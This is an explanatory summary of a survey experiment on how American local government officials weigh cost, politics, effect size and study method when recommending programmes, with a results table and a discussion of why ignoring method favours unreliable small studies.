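*What policymakers want* (Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos, 2026) tested which features of a study influence the people who run local programmes. In November 2025, 1,713 American local government workers saw pairs of invented programme evaluations and said which programme, if any, they would recommend. Each evaluation had randomly chosen details, such as cost, method and results.

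| Difference between programmes | Increase in chance of a recommendation (points) |
|---|---|
| A large effect instead of none | 28 |
| Favourable instead of unfavourable politics | 8.9 |
| Low instead of high cost | 5.7 |
| Can use existing staff, budgets or programmes | 5.4 |
| Statistically significant result instead of an insignificant one | 4.2 |
| 5,000 participants instead of 20 | 3.2 |
| Randomised trial instead of a focus group | 2.2 (not significant) |

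The officials were right to care about costs and politics, since a programme that the council will cancel is not worth starting. But their indifference to method is a serious problem, because weak studies produce large effects more easily. In a simple trial with 20 people, a useless programme would appear to produce a gain of 0.5 SD or more about one time in eight. With 5,000 people, this would almost never happen. Officials who choose the biggest reported effect will therefore often choose the least reliable study. Spohn and colleagues also found a halo effect, in which people trusted the same method more when the reported effect was large.

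Half of the participants said which programme they would put into practice, and the other half said which they would test in a pilot. The results were the same for both groups, but value-of-information reasoning implies they should have differed, because a huge effect in a focus group is a fair reason to run a pilot but a poor reason to adopt the programme across a city.

The survey is limited because only 0.7 per cent of the people invited took part, only 2.5 per cent of those were elected officials, and nobody had to live with the programme they chose. But researchers also make good decisions harder by often leaving out what a programme costs. Spohn and colleagues had an AI model check nearly 16,000 research documents and found that about 88 per cent described the method but only about 30 per cent gave the programme's cost. Without the cost, an official can't work out what chance of success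 would make a programme worth trying.
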